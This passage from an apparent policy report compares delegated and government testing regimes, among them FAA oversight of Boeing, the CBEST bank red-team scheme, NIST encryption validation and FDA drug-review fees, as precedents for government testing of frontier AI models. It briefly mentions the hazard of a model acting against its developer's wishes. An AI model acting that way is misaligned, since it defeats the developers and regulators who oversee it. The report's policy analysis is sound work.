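3. The FAA handed over more and more of the work. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The agency had at first kept the safety documents that covered MCAS, but it later delegated those too.
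4. In December 2015 a delegate asked colleagues whether the failure of one sensor could set off MCAS. Boeing kept the single sensor. In 2016 a delegate also raised concerns about MCAS activating repeatedly, but didn't pass them to the FAA.
5. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail further at low speed. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign.
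6. The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight, which crashed into the Java Sea. In March 2019 the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote this account and blame the FAA strongly, but less partisan investigators agree on the main points. According to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA's guidance also dealt poorly with new technology in an existing model. Some delegates didn't report what they knew, and no rule required them to.

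The international reviewers found that the FAA had two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programs, some of them new to the work, and doubted that 24 engineers were enough. With more people, the FAA might have kept the MCAS documents to review itself. But the reviewers thought the agency's existing specialists would probably have spotted the danger if they had known the details. Boeing had withheld some information, and FAA offices had failed to share what they had with each other. Extra staff could have missed the flaw too if they had seen the same incomplete documents.

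A regulator needs good experts and managers who listen to them. The House committee found that senior FAA officials had sided with Boeing against their own specialists over rudder cables on the 737 MAX and lightning protection on the 787.

The delegates were also under pressure. In a survey Boeing ran in November 2016, 39 percent of respondents had perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. People with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, but even much lower percentages would be cause for concern, because the delegates' job is to represent the government.

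### Reforms since 2020

Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law gives the FAA direct approval of individual delegates and requires it to appoint safety advisers to stay in touch with them, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*. It also bans putting undue pressure on delegates or giving them conflicting duties. The act repealed parts of a 2018 law that had directed the FAA to make full use of delegation to avoid delays, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*.

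The FAA has put much of this into practice. FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts* describes a policy that requires companies to investigate every allegation of interference and report the results, and lets delegates speak freely with FAA officials at any time. In October 2021 the agency ordered its staff to review every new delegate that aircraft and engine makers selected. These changes should restore the communication between delegates and the FAA that the 2005 program had reduced, though delegates still have to be willing to speak up.

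In February 2024, an expert panel that Congress had required the FAA to convene reported that some of Boeing's delegates, the employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf, doubted they could speak up without retaliation. The panel, which read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducted over 250 interviews, also found that senior managers and other employees had very different impressions of the company's safety culture. According to AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight*, Boeing had reorganized the delegates' unit to protect its roughly 1,000 members, but managers could still punish them through their pay and rankings. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

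Delegation also covers the final check on each finished plane, which is separate from design approval and leads to an airworthiness certificate. The FAA took over these checks and began issuing the certificates itself for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In January 2024, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Government inspectors at the end of the production line hadn't prevented a serious defect, so taking work back from a company doesn't by itself solve the problem.

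That October, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) judged those processes ineffective. The FAA couldn't tell whether Boeing was repeating the same violations, and it had no criteria for deciding when to return Boeing's delegated powers, according to AIN's *DOT IG* (2024). The FAA promised to set measurable criteria by the end of September 2025. The Senate Commerce Committee noted in a letter that this deadline fell six months after the FAA was due to decide whether to renew Boeing's authorization. The FAA renewed the authorization for three years in May 2025.

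From September 2025, Boeing and FAA inspectors issued airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks. After comparing eight months of results, the FAA found that the two groups had reported similar production quality, and it let Boeing issue all the certificates again from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026). *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, expects inspectors to spend more time looking for defects earlier in production.

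Alternating weeks is a good way to compare delegated and in-house checks, because both groups see planes from the same factories over the same months. But Boeing's delegates knew that the FAA was comparing them and may have been more careful than usual. The comparison also covered only finished planes, so it can't show whether delegates would now report a design flaw like the one in MCAS.

### CBEST: banks hire their own attackers

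Bank tests put more distance between the tester and the company being tested. Since 2014 the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority have used a scheme called CBEST, in which outside companies attack a bank's live computer systems in secret. The scheme also covers firms that run payment and trading systems. A regulator can request a test as part of routine supervision or after an incident, and a bank can ask for one itself.

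The Bank of England gives a rough length for each of the four phases:

1. **Initiation, about 6 weeks.** The regulator tells the bank to prepare for a test. The bank forms a small control group of senior staff, who manage the test and keep it secret from everyone else, including the security team. The regulator identifies the important services to test, such as payments, and agrees with the control group what the attackers should try to do. The bank then hires the attackers.
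2. **Threat intelligence, about 10 weeks.** One outside company studies who might attack the bank and how, and writes realistic scenarios. The regulator discusses these at a workshop before the attack begins.
3. **Penetration testing, about 14 weeks.** A testing company carries out the scenarios. It also assesses how well the bank detected the attack and responded.
4. **Closure, about 4 weeks.** The bank finishes its plan for fixing the weaknesses, and the regulator supervises the repairs.

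These phases add up to 34 weeks, or about eight months, but the average test takes 9 to 12 months. Hiring the attackers can cause delays because it depends on the bank's purchasing process and on which companies are available.

Fourteen weeks is about 70 working days. AISI had three to six working days with the frontier models whose test windows are public. A bank test can take fourteen weeks partly because the bank is already operating and isn't waiting for the result to launch a product.

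The bank pays both companies, so the regulator gets months of expert work without employing the experts. Professional Security quotes a specialist who counted 469 successful attack tactics in 13 CBEST tests, an average of 36 per test. At 14 weeks each, 13 tests would involve about 182 weeks of attacks. The regulator's own team, a mix of supervisors and cyber specialists, has to agree the scope, question the scenarios, read the reports and follow up the repairs. It also publishes a summary of the findings so other banks can learn from them (Bank of England, 2024).

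### How CBEST keeps testers honest

A tester who depends on banks for work might be tempted to go easy on them. CBEST reduces this risk by limiting banks to companies that the Bank of England has accredited. These companies must also belong to CREST, a professional body for cybersecurity firms that enforces a code of conduct. They must employ people who have passed exams in managing and carrying out simulated attacks, and these people sign off all the major work.

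A tester must also tell the regulator if it suspects that the bank left weak systems out of the test, warned its security team about the test or pressed for a flattering report. The bank must report testers who use underqualified staff or manipulate the results. The standard contract lets the regulator ask for drafts as well as final reports, which makes it harder for a bank to have embarrassing findings removed unnoticed.

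These rules work best against obvious cheating. If a tester ends a test a little early, the report may look much like an honest one, so the regulator needs specialists who can tell when an attack should have gone further.

Even an honest test has limits. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* recommends simulating attackers who already have privileged access, such as a dishonest employee, because defenses inside a network may be weaker than those at its edge. But criminals may have months to prepare and can break the law to learn about a bank's internal network. Testers can't, and the control group can stop a test that might damage a system. Testers also can't flood the bank's systems with traffic until the systems fail, as an attacker might. The specialist in Professional Security called CBEST tests "limited point in time assessments" and wanted banks to add continuous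 automated testing.

### The EU's version

CBEST inspired similar tests in the European Union. DORA TLPT's *TLPT, CBEST and TIBER-EU*, a guide for financial firms, traces them from CBEST through a 2018 European Central Bank framework to the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. Under the act, financial firms selected by national authorities or the central bank must undergo the tests, normally at least once every three years. The attack in each test must last at least 12 weeks.

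As in Britain, the firm pays and the authority approves the scope. But the act lets some firms use their own employees as attackers if the authority agrees and outsiders carry out every third test. The largest banks must always hire outsiders. Employees know the systems better than a hired team and cost less, but like Boeing's delegates, they may be reluctant to embarrass their managers.

### Encryption products: a queue for government review

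US agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive data must choose products that have passed a federal validation. NIST has run the validation program with Canada's cybersecurity agency since 1995. The maker hires a private, NIST-accredited laboratory to test the product and write a report. Government reviewers read the report, send the laboratory questions and issue a certificate if the answers satisfy them. The maker pays the laboratory and also pays NIST a fee towards the review.

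Laboratories can hire more testers when business is good, but the number of government reviewers doesn't grow automatically. Suppose laboratories submit 400 reports a year and the reviewers can finish 300. After one year, 100 reports are waiting, and a new one waits four months. After three years, 300 are waiting and the delay is a year, and adding laboratories would only make it longer.

Something similar happened at NIST, where reviews that had once taken months often took more than a year by about 2023. One cause was a new standard, FIPS 140-3, for which testing began in 2020. Makers hurried to submit products under the old standard while they still could, and then reviewers and laboratories had to learn the new one. Software updates add to the work because a changed product may need another review. An agency may therefore have to choose between the certified version and the one with the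 latest security fixes.

NIST has automated the part of testing that has clear right answers. To check whether a product encrypts data correctly, a NIST server sends it inputs and compares its outputs with the correct ones. It is harder to automate judgments about whether the design protects secret keys or whether the documents describe the product accurately. NIST has been working with laboratories and makers on ways to submit evidence for these judgments in a form that software can check.

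In 2024 NIST also started offering interim certificates, which require a lighter review and last two years instead of the usual five. Agencies get products sooner this way, but NIST relies more on the laboratory's work.

### The case for and against delegation

The three systems differ in how far the tester is from the company and how much of the work the government checks:

| | Aircraft | Banks (CBEST) | Encryption products |
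|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The maker's employees | Companies the bank hires | Laboratories the maker hires |
| Who approves the testers | The FAA | The Bank of England | NIST |
| What government staff do | Keep some tasks and oversee the rest | Agree the scope, read the reports and supervise repairs | Review every report |
| Main problem | Delegates withheld warnings | Each test covers a limited period | Long waits for review |

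A shortage of government experts has different effects in aircraft and encryption certification. NIST reviews every report, so when it has too few reviewers, products wait in a queue that frustrates companies but is visible to everyone. The FAA could delegate more tasks when it was busy, so the 737 MAX wasn't delayed, but fewer government engineers looked at its software.

Defenders of delegation argue that a manufacturer's engineers know its products better than any official could, and that governments will never have enough staff to check everything. The Eno Center for Transportation, a think tank, wants the FAA to delegate more so that it can focus its limited resources. Aviation authorities in other countries also delegate. Supporters can also cite the safety record of American airlines, which had one passenger death on about 90 million flights from 2010 to 2018.

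The record is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of those flights were on aircraft that the FAA had certified years earlier, when it delegated less. Pilots, airlines and air traffic controllers also deserve part of the credit. The figure covers only American airlines, so neither 737 MAX crash would have changed it.

The FAA's own employees have been among the strongest critics. In February 2017 three unions objected to a plan to cut direct involvement from about 40 percent of certification resources to 15 percent. PASS, NATCA and AFSCME's *Aircraft Certification “Transformation”* argued that the change would have "profound impacts on the safety of the transportation system". The unions thought it naive to expect a company to make the right decision every time when a lot of money was at stake. They warned that later audits would miss many flaws, and that airlines would have to repair whole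 fleets when flaws came to light.

The unions' warning fits what happened, although they had jobs to protect. The plan can't explain the crashes, because the FAA didn't reorganize until July 2017, after it had certified the 737 MAX. In a survey of FAA safety staff that ended in February 2020, 43 percent of those who replied also thought the agency delegated too much, though only a quarter of the staff took part.

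Delegation can also erode the knowledge a regulator needs to supervise the delegates. The international reviewers suspected that some FAA engineers couldn't properly assess the 737 MAX because they hadn't been involved enough in the work. Engineers who only read other people's conclusions get less practice at finding errors in them. The FAA can avoid this by keeping some difficult tasks for its own staff, even when a delegate could do them more cheaply.

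Hiring more overseers would cost far less than ending delegation. Doubling the number of engineers in the Boeing office from 24 to 48 would cost about $8.4 million a year at $350,000 each. That is less than half a percent of Elwell's $1.8 billion figure for ending delegation, though his figure covers other companies too. Each of the 1,500 delegates would get about an hour of an engineer's time a week instead of half an hour.

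The FAA would still have to fill the posts. Shepardson reported for Reuters in 2026 that a third of the positions were vacant in the FAA office that oversees United Airlines, and that inspectors had sometimes done remote inspections because there weren't enough of them to go in person. That office supervises an airline, not a manufacturer, but it recruits for the same agency. Licensing private auditors of AI, as some have proposed, would also require government staff who can tell a thorough test from a superficial one.

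## Statistical studies: what extra reviewers and deadlines did to drug approval

Applications to NIST's encryption program have arrived faster than reviewers could read them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines may be sold, faced similar complaints about delay until 1992, when Congress let it charge drug companies for reviews. The FDA hired about 1,000 more people for this work over eight years and promised to finish most reviews by set dates. The median wait for an ordinary new drug fell from 27 months to 14.

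There is good evidence that the new system made approvals faster. Some evidence also suggests that deadlines made some approvals worse, but the FDA's own economists dispute it.

Reviewing drugs is a different job from red-teaming. Companies run the trials, which typically take five to ten years and involve thousands of patients. FDA reviewers then judge the results, in applications that can reach 100,000 pages. They mostly don't test the drug themselves, and they don't attack it. The studies can therefore show how staff and deadlines affect the judging of evidence, but not how many more flaws a larger team of attackers would find.

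### How the 1992 law works

GAO's *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times* (2002) describes three fees under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. A company paid one fee when it applied for approval, and yearly fees for each factory that made its drugs and each drug that had no generic competitor. The FDA could use the money only for reviewing drugs and biologics, which are medicines derived from living sources.

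In return, the FDA accepted performance goals that it worked out with industry, patient and consumer groups. For standard drugs filed in 1997, the goal was to review 90 percent within 12 months. By 2002 the time limit had fallen to 10 months. That is still about ten times the 30 days that President Trump's 2026 order allows for early government access to an AI model. Priority drugs, which were expected to offer a significant benefit over existing treatments, had a six-month goal.

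The application fees in this table come from *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2004), and the other figures come from GAO.

| | Early figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reviewing drugs and biologics | 1,277 (1992) | 2,346 (2000) |
| All other FDA staff | 7,736 (1992) | 6,571 (2000) |
| Share of review spending paid by fees | 7% (1993) | Nearly 50% (2001) |
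| Fee for an application with clinical data | $100,000 (1993) | $573,500 (2004) |
| Median approval time, standard drugs | 27 months (1993) | 14 months (2001) |
| Median approval time, priority drugs | 21 months (1993) | 6 months (2001) |
| Median approval time, biologics | 15 months (1993) | 22 months (2001) |

The FDA gained 1,069 reviewers but lost 1,165 people elsewhere, including in the programs that oversee food and medical devices, so the agency as a whole didn't grow. The losses were partly due to a rule meant to stop Congress from replacing public money with fees. The FDA could collect fees only if it kept spending a minimum amount of its ordinary budget on drug reviews. Its officials couldn't tell exactly how much they had spent until the year ended, so they spent more than the minimum to be safe. They also took about $250 million from other work to cover pay raises that Congress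 hadn't funded.

The fees have remained a large part of the budget. In 2008 they covered about half of the $680 million the FDA expected to spend on new drug reviews, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

### Meeting the deadline without approving the drug

The goals require the FDA to answer an application, but a list of problems counts as an answer. Reviewers who finish late in the cycle may have no time to settle the remaining questions with the company. They can instead send a letter saying that the drug is approvable if the company resolves certain issues. The company then has to resubmit and wait for another review.

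This happened more often as the deadlines tightened. The FDA approved 54 percent of standard drugs and biologics in the first round of review in 1998, but only 37 percent in 2001. Both the agency and the industry acknowledged to GAO that applications were going through more rounds so that the FDA could meet its goals. For standard drugs with an active ingredient new to the US market, the median approval time rose from about 13 months in 1998 to 20 months in 2001, although the FDA had more reviewers than ever.

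Berndt and colleagues found an even wider gap between how often the FDA answered on time and how often it approved drugs. The agency generally met its review goals in the program's first five years, but only 14 percent of the standard drugs in their data were approved within 12 months. Judging the program by punctuality alone would have made it look much more successful than it was for patients.

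The FDA kept up its record of on-time reviews for a long time. GAO's *FDA Has Met Most Performance Goals for Reviewing Applications* (2012) supports this, and the trade publication Pink Sheet's *Missed Review Deadlines Are Reminder That On-Time Approvals Are A Goal* refers to more than a decade of very high on-time rates. Missed deadlines became common again during the COVID-19 pandemic, which explained only some of them.

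### How much difference the extra staff made

The most direct estimate comes from Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003), who studied 843 applications companies submitted between 1977 and 2000. The sample included 320 drugs that the FDA had rejected, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003). They compared review times with the number of FDA review staff at the time. They also looked at the disease each drug was for and each company's sales, recent applications and lobbying budget.

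Reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional staff. The data covered 15 years before the fees and eight years after, so the researchers could compare the effect of more money with the effect of getting it from industry. The amount of funding appeared to matter much more than its source.

The estimate can't apply to every increase in staff, because the 1,069 reviewers the FDA gained by 2000 would then have cut 35 months from a 27-month wait. The first hundred reviewers probably shortened the wait more than the tenth hundred did. Staffing is also a single figure for the whole agency, so 843 applications over 24 years give only about 24 different staffing levels if the figures are annual. Other changes over the same years, such as better computers, could account for part of the effect.

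Berndt and colleagues took a different approach. They noticed that approval times were already falling by about 1.7 percent a year before 1992, so a simple comparison of before and after would give the law too much credit. Using 662 approved drugs, they estimated an equation of this form:

log(months to approval) = *a* + *b* × (years since 1979) + *c* × (years since 1992, for drugs filed in 1992–1997) + *d* × (years since 1992, for drugs filed in 1997–2002) + characteristics of the drug

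Here *b* is the old trend, and *c* and *d* show how far each fee period departed from it. The characteristics included the type of disease, whether the drug had priority status and whether the company was American.

If the old trend had continued, approval times would have fallen from 24.2 months to 20.4 by 2002. They fell to 14.2 instead. By this estimate, the law accounts for 6.2 months of the 10-month drop, which the paper rounds to two-thirds.

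Approval times fell faster than the old trend by an estimated 7.6 percent a year in the first period and 3.6 percent a year in the second. Both rates are counted from 1992, so five years at the first rate and ten years at the second each put approval times about a third below the old trend. After 1997, then, approval times did little more than follow that trend, even though the deadlines were tighter.

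This method can't separate the effect of extra reviewers from the effect of deadlines, because the FDA got both at once. It also assumes that the old trend would have continued, which nobody can check. During the work, one of the four researchers, Tomas Philipson, was on leave from his university to advise the head of the FDA on economics. But the result broadly agrees with the staffing study, which used different data and a different method.

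### Why the gains slowed

One likely reason is that reviewers had more to do. The 1997 renewal of the law required the FDA to meet companies while they were still developing their drugs, and the agency scheduled 1,361 such meetings in 2001. FDA reviewers told GAO that a meeting involving every scientific discipline took between 125 and 545 hours of staff time. If all the meetings had been of this kind, they would have taken up the working time of about 95 people for a year, even at 125 hours each.

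The FDA also had trouble keeping the specialists it hired. From 1998 to 2000 it lost an average of 14.1 percent of its mathematical statisticians a year, compared with 7.3 percent across the federal government. Drug companies wanted people who knew how the FDA worked, and they could pay more. The FDA responded by raising the pay of about 250 reviewers under rules that allowed increases of up to 10 percent.

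The deadlines also left reviewers less time for training. The agency wanted them to spend about 20 days a year on training and professional development, but those who reviewed biologics managed only 12. In an industry survey, the share of companies saying that reviewers' lack of expertise delayed approvals rose from 17 percent in 1995 to 27 percent in 2000. Companies have an interest in blaming reviewers for delays, but they were also paying for the program and had little reason to want it to look like a failure.

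### Drugs approved just before a deadline

In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. They counted a problem if a drug left the market for safety reasons or received a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. In their first figures, 14 percent of drugs approved near the deadline had such a problem, compared with 3 percent of others.

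The FDA's economists, led by Clark Nardinelli, objected in a letter to the journal that the data contained errors. Carpenter agreed that his team had left out "four or five of the black box warnings" but replied that the FDA's own records had missed many as well. He published his raw data and a 151-page memo. The corrected figures, for drugs approved from 1993 to 2005, were:

- near the deadline: 15 percent of 88 drugs, or about 13
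- at other times: 5 percent of 226 drugs, or about 11

The gap shrank only slightly, but with so few problem drugs, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 18 percentage points.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, repeated the analysis with more data. They first checked whether deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug it hadn't yet approved. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, this chance was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. There was no such peak before 1992.

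A rush before a deadline could be harmless, since people often finish work when it is due. The researchers therefore took 337 drugs from the deadline era and compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with the rest. They adjusted for the disease, the year, the drug's novelty and priority status, and the company's experience.

| Later event | Odds ratio | Plausible range (95%) |
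|---|---|---|
| New black box warning | 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Company stopped selling a form of the drug | 1.54 | Includes no effect |

An odds ratio of 3.27 means that if 5 percent of other drugs received a new warning, about 15 percent of the near-deadline drugs would. The ranges, calculated from the paper's standard errors, are so wide that the study is much stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

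The researchers suggest that reviewers ran short of time for the last steps, such as writing the label and consulting outside advisers. In 2003, government inspectors reported that FDA staff complained of rushing to finish labels. Carpenter and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee, though the evidence was weaker for approvals in the last two months.

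### The FDA economists' reply and later studies

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 paper contained clear data errors and ignored other likely causes of safety problems. When they corrected the data and added those causes, the link was no longer statistically significant. Schick and four colleagues studied the question again in 2017, using more than 200 drugs that companies had submitted since November 1997. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation, reported that closeness to the deadline predicted neither warnings nor withdrawals. But only 11 of the drugs had left the market and 30 had received new warnings, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Some of the researchers also worked for the agency whose decisions they were defending.

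*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, also from 2017, covered 222 medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and found that those approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events. Yet medicines that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the others, so speed alone is unlikely to be the problem. Reviewers can probably approve a drug with strong evidence quickly and safely, while a doubtful one takes them up to the deadline. If so, some near-deadline drugs may have had more problems because they were riskier from the start, and more time might not have helped.

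*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) reduces this difficulty by looking at December, when regulators approve unusually many drugs although no formal deadline falls then. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, December accounted for 18.6 percent of approvals, compared with 8.3 percent if approvals were spread evenly. The researchers think officials want to finish pending reviews before the new year. There is no obvious reason why a drug should be more dangerous because its review ended in December.

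Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reports of side effects in both the United States and Europe, though the American result was weaker and only marginally significant. American approvals also surged in the week before Thanksgiving, and drugs approved that week had more reported side effects in the United States but not in Europe, where Thanksgiving isn't a holiday. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, and companies didn't seem to time their applications to get a December decision.

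Reports of side effects are a rough measure of safety, because doctors don't report every case and popular drugs attract more reports. The effect remained after the researchers allowed for each drug's US market size. They estimated that rushed reviews led to at least 1,400 deaths a year, but this assumes that the extra reported deaths were real and that the drugs caused them. They also couldn't measure how many patients benefited from getting a drug sooner, so they don't conclude that the rush did more harm than good.

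The December study has the best design of these, and it strengthens the case that hurrying harms the quality of reviews. In years when regulators left more of their approvals until December, the drugs approved that month had even more reported side effects, which suggests that workload, and so perhaps staffing, matters as well as the date. None of the studies compares well-staffed and poorly staffed reviews under the same deadline, so they can't show whether hiring more people would solve the problem.

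### Whether fees make the regulator dependent

Critics worry that an agency won't be strict with companies that pay its reviewers. The consumer group Public Citizen has made this argument for decades. In *GAO Report Backs Link Between Drug User Fees and Higher Rate* (Lurie, 2002), its deputy director of health research cited two kinds of evidence, one of which was a 1998 survey in which FDA doctors identified 27 recently approved drugs that they had opposed. The survey shows that managers sometimes overruled their experts, but without a similar survey from before 1992, it doesn't show that fees were the reason.

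Lurie also pointed to GAO's finding that companies had withdrawn a larger share of new drugs for safety reasons since the law passed. Over the longest period GAO examined, the increase was tiny. Of the 193 drugs approved in the eight years before the fees, 6 later left the market, or 3.1 percent. Of the 259 approved in the next eight years, 9 did, or 3.5 percent. One fewer withdrawal in the second period would have made the rates about equal. Within that period, the rate was 1.6 percent for drugs approved in the first four years of fees and 5.3 percent for those approved from 1997 to 2000. If the fees themselves had made the FDA careless, the rate should have risen in the first four years.

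Evidence on which companies get fast approvals also gives the critics limited support. Large companies get approvals sooner, as one would expect if the FDA favored its biggest customers. But in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, a study of 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000, Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) attributed this mainly to the FDA's familiarity with companies that apply often and its preference for drugs that are among the first to treat a disease. Familiarity can still be a risk, since reviewers may ask fewer questions of a company they know well.

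The fees could also influence the agency less directly. The law expires every five years unless Congress renews it, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates new goals with the industry. An agency that relies on fees for half of its review budget can't easily refuse those goals. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* notes that no law requires the FDA to meet its deadlines, but missing them could put tens of millions of dollars in future fees at risk, according to Carpenter and his 2012 coauthors. Wolfe (2014), the founder of Public Citizen's health research group, argued that the fees' effect on approvals goes beyond the money and probably comes partly from changes in law and attitude that accompanied each renewal. Such indirect influence is more plausible than the idea that reviewers approve a drug because its maker has paid, but it is also harder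 to test.

Several rules limit the companies' influence:

- **The fee buys a decision.** The FDA owes the company a complete review and an answer, which can be no. A company also can't reduce its fee because it disliked an earlier decision, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to promise Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab.
- **Congress keeps paying.** The minimum spending rule prevents fees from replacing public money entirely, though it contributed to the cuts in the FDA's other work. In 2002 Congress loosened it slightly, so that the agency no longer had to overspend to be safe.
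- **Some applicants don't pay.** Small companies making their first application and developers of drugs for rare diseases can get exemptions. These covered between 19 and 32 percent of applications a year from 1999 to 2001, so the FDA had to do more work than the fees paid for.
- **Some failures are public.** Since 2002 the FDA has had to announce on its website when a company doesn't finish a safety or effectiveness study that it owes after approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*.

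The 2002 renewal also let the FDA spend fees on monitoring side effects after a drug goes on sale, which earlier versions of the law had not allowed. The agency planned to spend about $71 million over five years and hire 100 people for this. The fees covered monitoring only during a drug's first two or three years on the market, when doctors and patients had historically discovered most side effects.

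## Comparing sectors: which precedents carry over to AI

Drug companies pay the FDA's fees because they can't sell a medicine in the United States without its approval. AI developers can release a model without asking AISI or CAISI, so neither body could copy this fee system without a change in the law. The other precedents also depend on conditions, several of which AI testing lacks.

### Studies that compare sectors

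*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine systems for auditing risky products and companies to work out whether governments or private firms should test advanced AI. Eight are American and cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defense contractors. The ninth is the EU's system for auditing large online platforms.

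The researchers rated each sector low, medium or high on seven features. Four of these make up what they call criticality:

- uncertainty about the risks, judged by the length of the sector's technical standards and the share still in draft
- possible harm to outsiders, judged by a national risk register
- the cost of checking a company's claims, judged by how invasive the tests are
- the sensitivity of the information, judged by government secrecy classifications

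The other three are public attention, market concentration and how specialized the auditors' skills must be.

Governments did more of the auditing themselves where criticality and market concentration were high. On average across all the features, where 1 is low and 3 is high, nuclear cybersecurity scored 2.66, aviation 2.43, finance 1.5 and accounting 1.43. Advanced AI scored anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86 because its risks and future market are so uncertain. The ratings therefore don't show whether AI is more like finance or nuclear power.

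For a government deciding who should run a particular test, Stein and colleagues suggest three steps:

1. Judge how critical the test is. If experts don't understand the risks well or the information is secret, the tester should be a public body or someone a public body appoints.
2. Find out who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. A large volume of routine tests favors private firms.
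3. Choose the kind of tester that fits both answers.

They therefore want governments to take a direct part in tests for national security dangers, especially when testers need more access than an ordinary user has. They would leave private auditors, under public supervision, to check developers' management and security and to run standard benchmarks.

They also estimated how many staff a public body would need. They took the number of government auditors in each sector and scaled it to the revenue of the American AI industry, then $25 billion a year:

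| Sector | Government audit staff | Scaled to AI's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Financial securities | 30 | Under 30 |

The researchers concluded that the United States would need hundreds of people if AI turned out to be highly critical. That is many more than CAISI has, but the figure is very rough, and they call their estimates a first approximation. The estimates scale with market size, and nuclear cybersecurity is a small market, so its 40 staff become as many as 2,000 for AI. Doubling AI revenue would double every estimate, even if developers released no more models than before.

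The study describes how governments divide up the work but doesn't measure whether the arrangements succeed. It also counts aviation as a sector where government is heavily involved at every stage, although manufacturers' own employees do most of the certification work for which the government is responsible.

Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* describes a similar project, which began in December 2024. The company gathered independent experts from fields including civil aviation, cybersecurity and finance, who wrote eight case studies. Microsoft based a white paper on these in August 2025. It stresses that tests need rigor, common standards and results people can interpret, and that governments and companies could work together to test AI products in use as well as the underlying models.

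Microsoft sells AI products, so it has an interest in how governments test them. Outsiders wrote the case studies, but Microsoft drew the lessons, and its call for partnership suits a business that might otherwise face compulsory tests. Partnership may still be a good idea. Stein and colleagues, who work at universities, also suggest mixed teams of officials, appointed experts and senior people from the developer.

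The Federation of American Scientists' more recent *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues for its policy by contrasting AI developers, who test their own models or choose who does, with makers of cars, toys, aircraft and drugs, who face independent checks. This overstates the difference. Carmakers run most emissions tests themselves, Boeing's employees approve much of Boeing's work, and drug companies run their own trials. But in those sectors the government can check the company's work and refuse approval, which AISI and CAISI can't do.

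### The argument from precedent

People who cite these sectors in favor of government testing of AI are relying on an argument with three premises:

1. The other sector faced a hazard comparable to the dangers of advanced AI.
2. Government testing capacity reduced that hazard.
3. The conditions that made this possible also hold for AI.

If all three are true, building similar capacity should make AI safer.

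The first premise is reasonable for some sectors. In all of them, outsiders can suffer from a company's mistakes and the company knows more about its product than the government does. Nuclear plants, airports and banks are the closest parallels to AI misuse, because their testers also have to think about deliberate attackers. None of them is a good parallel for a model that acts against its developer's wishes.

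The evidence for the second premise is weaker than the argument needs. Regulators' engineers helped expose Volkswagen's emissions cheating after university researchers had found the problem, and nuclear guards now lose fewer mock assaults, though the exercises have changed. Extra reviewers sped up drug approvals, but no study shows that they made drugs safer. Testing probably reduced the hazards, since it forced companies to fix real faults, but it is not known by how much.

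### Whether the conditions hold for AI

A regulator that can keep a product off the market can easily get access to it. AISI has no such power, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that granting it would take legislation. In the United States, Transformer points out, neither the rest of the government nor the developers have any legal duty to listen to CAISSI. The EU AI Office shows that a law can grant this power, but such a law works best in a market too important for the developer to leave. Even if Britain had made testing a condition of sale, it still wouldn't have gotten access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organizations.

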